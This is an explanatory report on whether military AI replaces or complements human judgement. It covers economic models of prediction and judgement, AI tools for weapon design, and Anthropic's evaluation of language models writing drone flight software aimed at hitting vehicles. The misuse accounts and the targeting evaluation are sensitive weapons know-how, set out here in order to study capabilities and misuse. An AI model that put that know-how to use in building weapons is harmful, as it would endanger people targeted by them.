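# Whether military AI can replace human judgement, knowledge and intuition in weapon design and operations, or only complement them

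## What does it mean for AI to substitute for people or to complement them?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and arms makers use for work that used to need a human mind, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, flying aircraft, ranking targets, drafting plans and designing components. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for a person to accept or reject, from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. It also describes a large group of more routine programs for maintenance, logistics and office work. The paper uses a working definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which an AI system works towards objectives that people set, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and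 improves by learning from data.

Analysts disagree about whether AI will replace the people who fight wars and design weapons. Many policymakers assume that automated systems could take the place of soldiers, according to Georgia Tech's account of research by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) concludes instead that AI is "not a simple substitute for human decision-making", and that people will become more important in armed forces that rely on it more. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because people use "replace" to mean several different things.

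### Substitutes and complements

A machine substitutes for a person on a task when it does the task to the required standard without that person. It complements a person when more or better machines make the person's work more valuable.

Economists distinguish substitutes from complements by how having more of one thing changes the value of the other. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) explains complements with the example of bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Margarine is a substitute for butter, so when margarine gets cheaper, people want less butter. Let V(m, h) be the value of what an organisation produces with an amount m of machine capability and an amount h of human skill. Machine capability and human skill are complements where ∂²V/∂m∂h is positive, meaning that an extra unit of human skill adds more value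 when the machines are better, and substitutes where it is negative.

The same technology can substitute for some people and complement others. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives the example of the spreadsheet, which appeared in the late 1970s. Before then, a bookkeeper who changed one assumption in a set of accounts had to recompute by hand every figure that depended on it. Spreadsheet software did this faster, more cheaply and more often, so it substituted for people on that task. It complemented accountants and analysts, whose main work was deciding what to calculate and what the answer meant, by making each hour of their work more productive.

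### A task, a job and a force

The spreadsheet example also shows why it matters exactly what the machine replaces. AI can substitute for people at one level and complement them at the next. The first level is the task, a single piece of work such as recomputing a column of figures. The second is the job, the set of tasks one person does. The third is the number of people a firm or an armed force needs.

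Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, followed US occupations between 1980 and 2018, while computers took over much routine clerical work, including that of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. The number of these workers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but those who remained became more valuable, and their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to about $18. Stock and inventory clerks also lost routine tasks to computers, but their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.43.

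Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to which tasks automation left for people. In their model, each worker must be able to do every task in the job that isn't automated. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerk's job and left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. In the inventory clerk's job, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as flagging items whose price had fallen below a set level, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because faster clerks met all the demand there was.

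Much also depends on whom one counts. The radio programme Planet Money reckoned that the United States lost 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the 35 years after the launch of VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, and gained 600,000 for other kinds of accountant, according to a commentary titled *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*

Software that finds vehicles in drone footage substitutes for a military analyst at searching. Someone still has to work out what the vehicles are doing there, and an analyst who no longer searches can do that for far more hours of footage, so the software complements the analyst in the rest of the job. The air force then needs fewer analysts if its commanders want the same amount of footage examined, but it may need more if faster searching leads them to fly ten times as many drones. Prices partly settle such questions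 in commerce, whereas in war how much of anything a force needs depends heavily on the enemy.

There is some historical support for expecting people to keep a role alongside military AI. According to a blog post from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, the tank replaced the cavalryman's horse but left the cavalryman with a wider role in the tank. That account is fair, but the tank still needed a crew to make its decisions, so it is weaker evidence about machines that make some decisions themselves.

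### How machines learn

Early AI programs followed rules written by human experts. Agrawal and colleagues recount that these programs played good chess and guided factory robots in tightly controlled settings, but by the 1980s it was clear that they could not work in less controlled ones. Machine learning programs adjust themselves to fit data instead of following hand-written rules.

The simplest form is learning from labelled examples. Developers supply many photographs of faces, each with the right name, and the program finds which patterns in the images go with which names. The program is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the early layers come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers to combinations of these, such as a face. When the network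 gives a wrong answer during training, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error, and this is repeated a very large number of times. Weapon makers use the same family of methods. Wood and colleagues report that the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting software learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. A network of this kind can perform very well on images that resemble its training data but poorly on others. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between training conditions and conditions of use.

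In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a score, and changes itself to score higher next time, so it needs no list of right answers. Learning air combat this way in real aircraft would destroy many of them, so developers train the program in a simulator, which also runs much faster than real time. The German company Helsing used reinforcement learning for Centaur, software that flies and fights a combat aircraft, and says that Centaur can gather decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. People still build the simulator and decide how to score the program, and a mistake in either affects how the program flies.

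Language models learn general patterns of language and fact from vast amounts of text, often with images. Developers then refine them, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer verifies as correct. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An AI agent combines a language model with tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and with code that lets it plan, act and revise its plan after seeing the result. The user sets the agent's goal in ordinary language. Because an agent can attempt a long chain of tasks, while a target recogniser does only one, agents raise the question of whether AI could replace people in whole jobs as well as in single tasks.

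### The decision cycle

Officers usually describe an operation as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act), a term introduced by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of a manual that the US Marine Corps first issued in 1996, explains the steps. Commanders observe by taking in information about their own forces, the surroundings and the enemy. They orient by making estimates and assumptions to work out what the information means for them. They decide, either on the spot or through a deliberate plan. They act by passing on the decision, supervising how it is carried out and watching what happens. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. A large force runs many such loops at once. Speed relative to the enemy is what counts, because the slower side's actions fit the real situation less with each cycle.

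Goldfarb and Lindsay match these steps to the four parts of any decision: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means using available data to fill in missing information, such as what an object is or what will happen next. In their history of military automation, industrial machinery first took over much of the acting, digital sensors and networks then took over much of the observing, and AI is now beginning to do some of the orienting. Each time, people's work tended to shift to another part of the loop. Wood and colleagues place AI somewhat further along the loop, because decision-support systems can also draw up and rank courses of action, the plans from which a commander chooses.

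People and computers have long divided some work between them. The U.S. Marine Corps manual that opens with a fictional battle, *Operation VERBAL IMAGE*, leaves the steering of a missile in flight to computers alone, because nothing else is fast and precise enough. It reserves tactics and strategy for skilled, experienced people, on the grounds that both require judgement and intuition.

Some economists use "judgement" narrowly, to mean working out how good or bad each outcome would be. An air-defence officer who asks how likely a radar contact is to be a bomber wants a prediction. The officer then uses judgement to weigh the harm of shooting down an airliner against the harm of letting a bomber through. Soldiers ordinarily use the word more broadly, to mean deciding well under uncertainty, which includes both the prediction and the weighing of harms. Intuition is a quick judgement reached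 by recognising a situation, without conscious step-by-step reasoning. The Marine Corps uses "knowledge" to mean information that someone has checked for reliability and relevance and fitted into a picture of the situation. For weapon designers, the word must also cover tacit knowledge, the skill and know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words.

### The stages of weapon design

Weapon design has its own stages and takes years, whereas one turn of the decision cycle may take seconds. Military staffs write a requirement, which states what the weapon must be able to do. Engineers compare concepts that might meet it, such as a missile or a drone. In detailed design, they settle the shapes, materials, circuits and code. They test the design in computer simulations, then test physical prototypes. Finally, a factory must produce the weapon in quantity and to a consistent standard. A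 bad test result can send the project back several stages.

Some programmes follow the stages more strictly than others. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, contrasts two approaches. In linear development, the requirement is complete and fixed at the start, and teams develop hardware and software separately through a series of milestones. In iterative development, the requirement changes as the team learns from modelling, tests and users, and the team first aims to build a basic version that forces can field and then improve. GAO finds that the largest US programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. In November 2025 the US Department of Defense adopted a strategy to speed them up, partly by replacing its formal process for comparing concepts.

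The value of replacing people at one stage of a programme depends on which stages follow it. Suppose software takes over drafting and can draw a thousand airframes overnight. If the test range can fly only ten of them, the engineer who chooses the ten becomes more valuable, and the programme may finish no sooner than before.

### Four different claims

The claim that AI cannot replace a commander or a designer can mean four different things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

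One claim is that AI cannot do the work, even in principle, so a single machine that did the work would refute it. Military theorists tend to make this claim. For example, the Internet Governance Project's post, drawing on Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot*, lists the fears, beliefs and values that shape strategy among the "domains machines cannot enter".

A more modest claim, and the one technical researchers usually make, is that AI cannot do it yet. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, lists housework by robots and text that is very reliably free of false statements among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Such claims need a date and can become outdated within months.

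A limit of today's AI is not necessarily a permanent one. The Marine Corps manual moves from one to the other in consecutive sentences. It first says that judgement is beyond "any current artificial intelligence or expert system", which was a claim about the 1990s. It then says that no procedures or rules, however complex, could capture judgement, which is a claim about all machines, including future ones. The argument from rules was stronger when computers mostly followed rules that people had written. Neural networks can recognise faces, although nobody can write down the rules for doing so. Command may still be beyond them, but our inability to write down rules for it does not prove that.

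Some scholars of economics and security make another claim, that using AI in a certain way brings no military advantage. Goldfarb and Lindsay, for example, expect an enemy facing an AI that is good at one problem to change the problem, so that wars drag on with ambiguous results. This could be true even if the AI performs its task perfectly, and only the course of real conflicts can test the claim properly.

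Finally, ethicists and lawyers are usually the ones who claim that AI ought not to do certain things, whether or not it can. Wood and colleagues set out one version of this claim, that software that recommends targets may let people hand over the morally and legally weighty decision about who might live or die. Better accuracy would address the separate worry that such software picks the wrong targets, but not this one.

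## Does cheaper machine prediction make human judgement more valuable?

Goldfarb and Lindsay use the economics of complements to argue that armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more on their people. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction cheaper, which should raise the value of its complements, data and judgement. Reliable data and clear judgement are scarce in war, and the judgement has to come from people.

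This section uses "judgement" in the economists' narrow sense. Goldfarb (2025), in *The Disruptive Economics of AI*, illustrates it with a scene from the film *I, Robot*. A robot finds a detective and a girl drowning. It predicts that the detective has a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, and it rescues the detective, who later says that 11% was more than enough. He accepts the robot's predictions but rejects its engineers' rule that every life counts the same.

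Setting a mission's objectives and limits, such as the rules of engagement, is the military equivalent of writing the robot's rule. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can help little with this, because these choices depend on political preferences and moral values. They expect AI to help more with managing an operation, which mixes prediction and judgement. Commanders also have to motivate their troops, and troops who understand why they are fighting can judge well for themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay don't think AI can replace this kind of leadership.

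Lindsay develops the premise about data in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Commercial AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, whereas wars are rare and unpredictable. This is truer of whole wars than of the tasks within them. Nobody can collect data on a thousand wars between great powers, but an army can photograph a great many tanks, and Helsing can simulate decades of air combat. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for such differences by sorting military work according to how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

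| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work as a team (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, where peacetime bureaucracy has already structured the work clearly. An autonomous weapon may also have a clear goal, but if its data are poor, it may fire on civilians or friendly troops. In intelligence, sensors supply masses of data, but someone has to notice when a change of mission makes them irrelevant.

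Under this argument, AI can substitute for people on some tasks. The argument's strength depends on how much of war involves poor data or difficult judgement, and both can change. An army that films every drone attack has more data each month. But Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to poison data, spread disinformation and present morally controversial targets, making judgement harder just as AI makes it more important.

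The last step of the argument has a difficulty, because a shortage of judgement could also make AI less valuable, just as bread is worth less without butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. In that case, AI might make good judgement more valuable, or the lack of judgement might make AI nearly worthless. A formal model by Goldfarb and the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans shows when each happens.

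### What a prediction is worth

In the 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues, a decision-maker faces one of two possible situations and chooses between a safe action, worth S in both, and a risky one, worth either a larger amount R or a smaller amount r. A prediction reveals which situation the decision-maker is in, and judgement reveals whether the risky action is worth R or r in a given situation. Judgement takes time, and delay lowers the value of whatever the decision-maker does next.

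Suppose a patrol is hiding beside a road when an enemy lorry approaches. The lorry carries fuel with probability 0.55 and ammunition with probability 0.45. Holding fire keeps the patrol hidden, which is worth S = 6. Firing is worth R = 10 if losing the cargo would seriously disrupt the enemy's plans, and r = 0 if it wouldn't. The commander hasn't yet worked out whether losing either cargo would do so, and gives each a 50% chance. Firing is therefore worth 5 on average, so a commander who has to act at once holds fire.

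Let q be the quality of the commander's judgement, measured as the average share of value that remains after the commander has thought about one cargo. In the model, q = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), where λ is the chance of finding the answer in each period and δ is the share of value that remains after one period's delay. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, q is about 0.91. A commander who judges instantly has q = 1.

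If an AI identifies the cargo, the commander has to think only about that cargo. Half the time firing turns out to be worth 10, and half the time the commander holds fire, which is worth 6. The average is 8, which the delay reduces to 8q. The commander can also hold fire immediately, so the decision with the prediction is worth the larger of 8q and 6.

Without the prediction, the commander can choose among three plans:

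- Hold fire at once, which is worth 6.
- Think only about fuel, the likelier cargo, and fire if fuel is worth destroying. Firing is then worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.75, because the commander still doesn't know about ammunition. The whole plan is worth q(½ × 7.75 + ½ × 6) = 6.875q.
- Think about fuel and, if it is worth destroying, think about ammunition as well, then fire only if both are. This plan is worth q(½ × 8q + ½ × 6) = 4q² + 3q.

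The prediction is worth the difference between the best the commander can do with it and the best the commander can do without it:

| Judgement quality (q) | Best plan without the prediction | Value without | Value with | Worth of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Hold fire at once | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Hold fire at once | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | Think about fuel only | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
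| 0.97 | Think about fuel, then perhaps ammunition | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | Think about fuel, then perhaps ammunition | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

When q is 0.7, the commander judges so slowly that thinking isn't worth the delay, even about a known cargo, so the prediction is worth nothing. At 0.8, thinking is worthwhile, but only with the prediction. The prediction's value rises until q reaches about 0.969. Above that, the commander judges quickly enough to think about both cargoes without the prediction. Faster judgement then helps a commander without the prediction more than one with it, because the commander without it may have to judge twice, so the prediction's value falls.

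Prediction and judgement are complements where the last column rises with q and substitutes where it falls. Proposition 2 of the paper states generally that they are complements below a threshold of judgement quality and substitutes above it. Agrawal and colleagues also summarise their result by saying that the two are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. That condition concerns the low end of the range, below 0.75 in this example, where the prediction adds nothing.

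Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement in war notoriously difficult, which would put many commanders in the upper rows of the table. The model partly supports their conclusion there. A commander who improves from 0.8 to 0.85 gains 0.4 with the AI and nothing without it, so the AI makes better judgement more valuable. But the same AI is useless to a commander at 0.7. An armed force that buys AI without improving its commanders may therefore get little for its money. The fall at the top matters less because it is small with these numbers and affects only very quick judges.

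The basic model assumes that decision-makers may be slow to judge but are never wrong, and that the AI never makes a wrong prediction, such as mistaking fuel for ammunition. Real commanders and target recognition systems both make mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues later distinguish how often predictions arrive from how accurate they are, and find that accuracy matters relatively more as judgement improves.

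### Judging in advance

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, but people can judge beforehand and program the result, so they don't have to be present when a machine acts. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this leads to automation. One judgement can then govern many cases, which encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. Where cases vary too much, someone has to judge each prediction as it arrives, and decisions spread to more junior people. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

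Agrawal and colleagues extend their model to many situations, ordered from the most common to the rarest, and speculate about whether people or machines would handle each. In common situations, people already know the best action and can program it. In the rarest, the AI can't tell one situation from another, so the best response is a default that works reasonably well on average, which a machine can also follow. People would judge only the situations in between, which the AI can recognise but for which nobody has programmed a response.

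Suppose a weapon may meet 100 equally likely situations. Its AI recognises 40 of them, and engineers have programmed responses to 30 of those, which leaves 10 for people to judge. If a better AI recognises 60, people must judge 30 if engineers program nothing more, but only 5 if engineers have programmed responses to 55. So better prediction gives people more to judge only while recognition improves faster than programming. Agrawal and colleagues point out that programming may well catch up, because each human judgement gives engineers something to study and encode.

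Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate, because nobody knows how to do better than the default. But a default is less dependable in war than in business. If a weapon holds fire on everything it can't identify, an enemy who learns this can make its vehicles hard to identify. Someone then has to notice and use fresh judgement to revise the default.

In a later model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) find that better AI tools may make full automation less attractive (*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*). A worker in the model repeatedly improves a piece of work and stops when they can't find anything else to improve. An automated system does the same using judgement that people specified in advance, which Agrawal and colleagues assume can be no better than the judgement of a person doing the work.

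Small differences in skill compound when a plan is improved over several rounds. Suppose each round makes one improvement, and work stops the first time none is found. A staff officer who has a 0.9 chance of spotting an improvement in each round makes nine on average. Software that is nine-tenths as good at spotting them has a 0.81 chance and makes only about 4.3. If better tools raise the value of the officer's work but don't improve the software, the gap widens. That assumption is hard to defend when the same advance in AI improves both. For example, a language model that helps an officer draft a plan could also improve the software that might replace the officer.

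### Knowing what to do and spotting what to improve

The 2025 model also narrows the original claim by splitting judgement into two kinds. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given situation, much as in the 2018 model. Opportunity judgement is recognising that something is worth starting or improving. Agrawal and colleagues show that opportunity judgement always complements the tools in their model, because each opportunity a person spots is worth more when it is easier to act on. They write that payoff judgement is "not necessarily a complement".

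People with a better tool put in less effort. An intelligence analyst whose software marks vehicles may look at the images less carefully. If the software adds more accuracy than the analyst's less careful work removes, reports improve, and a commander with good payoff judgement, who knows what to do with accurate reports, benefits especially. If the two effects cancel, reports are no more accurate than before, and good payoff judgement adds nothing to the value of the software. The effects cancel exactly in one version that Agrawal and colleagues work through. In another, based on medical diagnosis, accuracy rises and good judgement still makes the software more valuable.

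Evidence that separates these skills is scarce. The best example Agrawal and colleagues cite comes from a university debating competition, where Roldán-Monés (2024) gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants. It helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the AI replaced skill in putting an argument into words and complemented judgement about which arguments to make. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure judgement separately, and debating is very different from combat.

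### Can AI do the judging?

In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues treated judgement as exclusively human because AI then had no way to work out what people value, apart from simple experiments in closed environments. AI can now do this at least partly. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions* describes an example from self-driving cars. Developers link a car's sensor data to human drivers' steering and braking, and the software learns to predict what a person would do. The drivers' choices reflect how they weigh speed against danger, so the software can learn some of that weighing without anyone writing it down. Developers of language models do something similar when they reward answers that people prefer. An officer can now ask such a model to draft a mission's objectives, compare the harms of two options or list the information it would need before giving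 advice.

Some military software already does part of the judging. In the US campaign against Iran in 2026, the Maven Smart System generated courses of action, down to the choice of munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also reportedly assessed the legal grounds for strikes before a person saw the options, according to BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*. An article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay about the importance of people, but predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgement in command will become increasingly blurred.

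Goldfarb has conceded much of this objection. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb admitted not anticipating how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and agreed that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgement. Goldfarb still sees limits, because there may never be enough data on some kinds of judgement, people's judgements change, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Goldfarb agreed with co-host Andrey Fradkin that people have that last problem too.

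The other host, Seth Benzell, gave the example of software that has learned to treat a crowd with umbrellas as a sign of rain, and then encounters protesters who carry umbrellas as a symbol. Fradkin answered that a modern reasoning model with internet access could check the forecast and read the news. Goldfarb said that deciding how much effort to spend on checking is itself judgement, and Fradkin suggested that the model might already have that judgement. Goldfarb finally replied that even a very accurate model will sometimes be wrong, and that people have to decide how to behave given its error rate. That is true, but a machine could also advise on that decision, so this doesn't by itself limit what machines can do.

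The definition of judgement is part of the problem. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes Goldfarb as defining it as "Anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data". If everything a machine learns to do counts as prediction, judgement stays human by definition, however much work machines take over. That would not help an army estimate how many planners it will need.

The better reply is that values come from people. Lindsay argues in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that people have preferences, values and commitments about what happens in the world, and that AI systems intrinsically don't. Goldfarb argues that machines built to serve people will always need people to tell them what people want. Neither point shows that a machine can't work out what its users want in a particular case. Staff officers routinely do this for absent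 or busy superiors, sometimes in support of aims they don't share. If AI becomes good at it, people would still supply the aims, but perhaps only a few people would do so, and only occasionally. AI would make most soldiers more important only if many people must exercise judgement often and in the middle of operations.

Some of the people who decide what matters may not be soldiers. Goldfarb says in the interview that when an organisation chooses an AI vendor, it also delegates part of the decision about what matters to that vendor. A vendor's values can conflict with its customer's. BISI reports that the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its technology for autonomous weapons.

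Even if AI takes over some judging, the judging left to people could become more valuable because they would have more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs made up of essential tasks, in which doing one badly reduces the value of the rest. A commander who no longer has to compare supply routes can think harder about whether to attack, and making that decision better increases the value of a good supply plan. The extra time is useful only while people make such decisions better than a machine would. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), warns that a job may instead shrink, and that the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

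## How much of a weapon designer's work can AI do?

Whether a designer's job shrinks or becomes more valuable depends on which parts of it AI takes over. AI can now draft specifications, select components, lay out wiring diagrams, read test images and write flight software, sometimes in minutes rather than the hours engineers need. People still decide what each design has to do, supply the data and set the limits. There is less evidence about the last stages, building and testing the weapon.

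Several of the boldest claims come from China, through short newspaper accounts of papers in Chinese engineering journals. Experts told Euronews journalist Desmarais (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear. For each claim, it helps to check exactly what the researchers compared.

### Requirements and concepts

Language models can write the documents that begin a weapon programme, such as a requirement and firms' proposals for meeting it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who had the company's model, Claude, draft a specification for a system that aims and times a ship's defence against torpedoes, along with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next one. Anthropic believes that the user had links to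 a Chinese defence manufacturer, and that Claude reduced the time spent on writing and on the usual rounds of human review.

Claude therefore did much of the work of a technical writer and some of a reviewer's. This doesn't show that the proposal was good, since it still had to win a manufacturer's approval, and the system would then face technical certification and operational testing. A model that reviews its own draft may also repeat the draft's mistakes. If the draft assumes that torpedoes are slower than they are, the model may accept the assumption because it is relying on the same training texts, while an officer who has tracked real torpedoes might notice the error.

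Once the requirement is set, engineers compare concepts. *RocketAgent* (2026), a paper on AI in rocket-engine design, describes some earlier systems for this stage. The developers of one, iDesignGPT, built it to support people who are developing and evaluating concepts. According to the paper, they had experts assess its work on six public design challenges and ran controlled studies with users. Such studies can show that AI complements designers, but not that an armed force could let AI choose between a missile and a drone.

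### Components and layouts

AI has been used in detailed design to select bearings, which tanks, missiles, ships and drones all need to support turning shafts and reduce friction. In 2026 researchers at Chongqing University described a bearing-design system called ChatBearing in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of weapons engineering. It combines language models with calculation tools and a database of thousands of bearing records, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a Mexican university's summary of newspaper coverage. ChatBearing analyses the requirement, calculates the loads, selects a bearing and predicts how long it will last.

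The researchers tried ChatBearing on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on the drivetrains of electric cars. It cut design time from several hours to less than three minutes and reduced the total weight of the bearings. These gains are at the design stage, and the lighter bearings are an improvement only if they last.

Bearing selection suits software because engineers wrote down its rules long ago. The standard formula for the life of a ball bearing is L = (C/P)³, where L is the number of revolutions, in millions, that 90% of such bearings survive, C is the load rating in the manufacturer's catalogue, and P is the load in use. A program can apply the formula to thousands of bearings almost instantly, but the answer is only as accurate as the estimate of P. If the real load is a quarter higher than the designer assumed, the bearing lasts about half as long as predicted.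 Someone therefore still has to find out what conditions a helicopter's gearbox will operate in, which may require expensive tests.

The best-known Chinese claim concerns warships. *In China, AI warship designer did nearly a year's work*, by Chen in the South China Morning Post, reports that a military-funded team used AI to design a ship's electrical layout in about a day, while people using the most advanced computer tools took 300 times as long. The team, from the China Ship Design and Research Centre, reported "100 per cent accuracy" on more than 400 tasks and called the system ready for engineering use, although it also saw room for improvement.

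*先验规则和深度学习融合驱动的舰船电气图纸布局方法* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on laying out ships' electrical drawings, appears to describe the same system. The journal and the senior engineer, Luo Wei, are the same. The program starts from a list of which components connect to which. It produces a first version using rules drawn from the structure of existing diagrams, and a neural network then improves the arrangement. The team checked the program on seven typical drawings from one type of ship. In a larger sample, it routed the wiring in 99.1% of drawings within ten seconds.

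If this is the system in the newspaper, it draws circuits that someone has already designed. "100 per cent accuracy" would then most likely mean that the drawings show every connection on the list correctly. That is useful, because mistakes in a ship's design can take many hours to find. But an accurate drawing can still show a ship with too few generators, or one in which a single hit cuts the power to every pump. Human engineers also supplied the examples, as hi-tech.ua, a technology news site, reports that the system used ten years of data from earlier projects.

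Doing one task 300 times faster may speed up the whole design only slightly. If a task makes up a share f of the design work and software does it s times faster, the whole design speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/s). If layout is a tenth of the work and s is 300, the factor is about 1.11, and even instant layout would barely improve on that. The schedule may shorten by even less, because other teams work on the hull and engines at the same time.

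Faster design also matters less to a country that already builds ships quickly. China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026) reports that China had 63.3% of the world's shipbuilding output in the first half of 2026. By its account, the country has ranked first for 16 years, which is too long for AI design to explain the lead. The experts the newspaper cites expect AI to strengthen China's technological position if shipbuilders use it well.

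### Longer chains of work

AI would speed up design much more if it could carry out a long series of tasks. Computers already do most of engineers' calculations, but the engineers decide which calculation to run next, check the result and pass it to the next program. Language models can now do some of this work.

In *RocketAgent*, a single AI agent plans and carries out the design of a thrust chamber, the part of a liquid-fuelled rocket engine where propellants burn and produce thrust. The agent maintains the plan, and a shared record carries each result to the next task. Fixed checks guard against the unsupported statements that language models tend to make. The agent does some of the coordinating work in an engineer's place, but people decide in advance which tools it can use and which results are acceptable.

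*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) tests agents on parts with more than a thousand adjustable parameters, such as lengths and angles. In one set-up, an agent could simulate only 14 designs, and had to predict the results and explain its choice for each one. Changing one parameter at a time would soon have used up the simulations, so the agent had to work out from each result what to try next, much as an engineer would.

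In this experiment, people had already chosen the quantity to improve, the limits that a valid design must respect and the controls that the agent could use. At the end, they asked the agent to list any changes it would have made if the controls had allowed them. A good answer could show that the part needs a different shape. That would be closer to invention than to adjustment, and an agent's skill at adjusting a given shape is only weak evidence that it can redefine the problem in this way.

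Someone also has to take responsibility for the design. *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing design systems built on language models lack the explainability and robustness that human designers offer. An engineer who approves a rocket engine needs to know why its walls are as thick as they are, and whether they will hold if the engine runs hotter than planned. A record of every calculation helps with the first question, but it helps with the second only if the calculations covered the hotter case.

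Another obstacle is that much of weapon designers' work takes place on classified networks with no internet connection. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that many Chinese experiments therefore remain exploratory and confined to less sensitive research. This limit is not permanent, because an organisation can run some models on its own computers. Anthropic found one user in China, apparently a defence researcher, who ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. However, the models that anyone can download tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones, and Anthropic's tests on flight software give some idea of the difference.

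### Writing flight software

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports on whether language models can write the software that steers a small drone. Each model received a written brief and a simulated drone with a camera. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote the code, launched the drone, and received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight. It then revised the code and launched again. The models worked alone, with no internet access.

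In one task, the drone had to fly into a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first camera image. Each model made five attempts at each of nine settings, with twelve launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches per model. The launches varied at random so that a model couldn't memorise a single scenario, but every model faced the same set. Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are versions of Claude, and Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. The table gives the percentage of launches that hit.

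| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, high-visibility vehicle | 80 | 70 | 53 | 15 | 5 |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47 | 20 | 17 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Low-contrast vehicle | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine settings | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Obstacles beside the road and changes of speed reduced Opus 5's score against a moving vehicle from 47% to 30%. No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys. Writing code that copes with an enemy trying to avoid being hit was therefore much harder than writing code for easy conditions.

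The percentages count every launch, including early ones in which the code still had faults, so they reflect both how quickly a model reached working code and how well that code then performed. A model that missed on its first two launches and hit on the other ten would score 83%, even if its final code never missed. The lowest scores are also based on very few hits. Opus 5's 8% is five hits in 60 launches, and all five could have come from one successful attempt.

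Opus 5 also worked differently from the other models. It changed about 9% of its lines of code between launches, while Mythos Preview changed 25% and restructured its program far more often. Only Opus 5 tested its code in its own simple simulation before using up a launch. Anthropic thinks these habits helped it. If so, the model contributed good engineering practice as well as speed at writing code.

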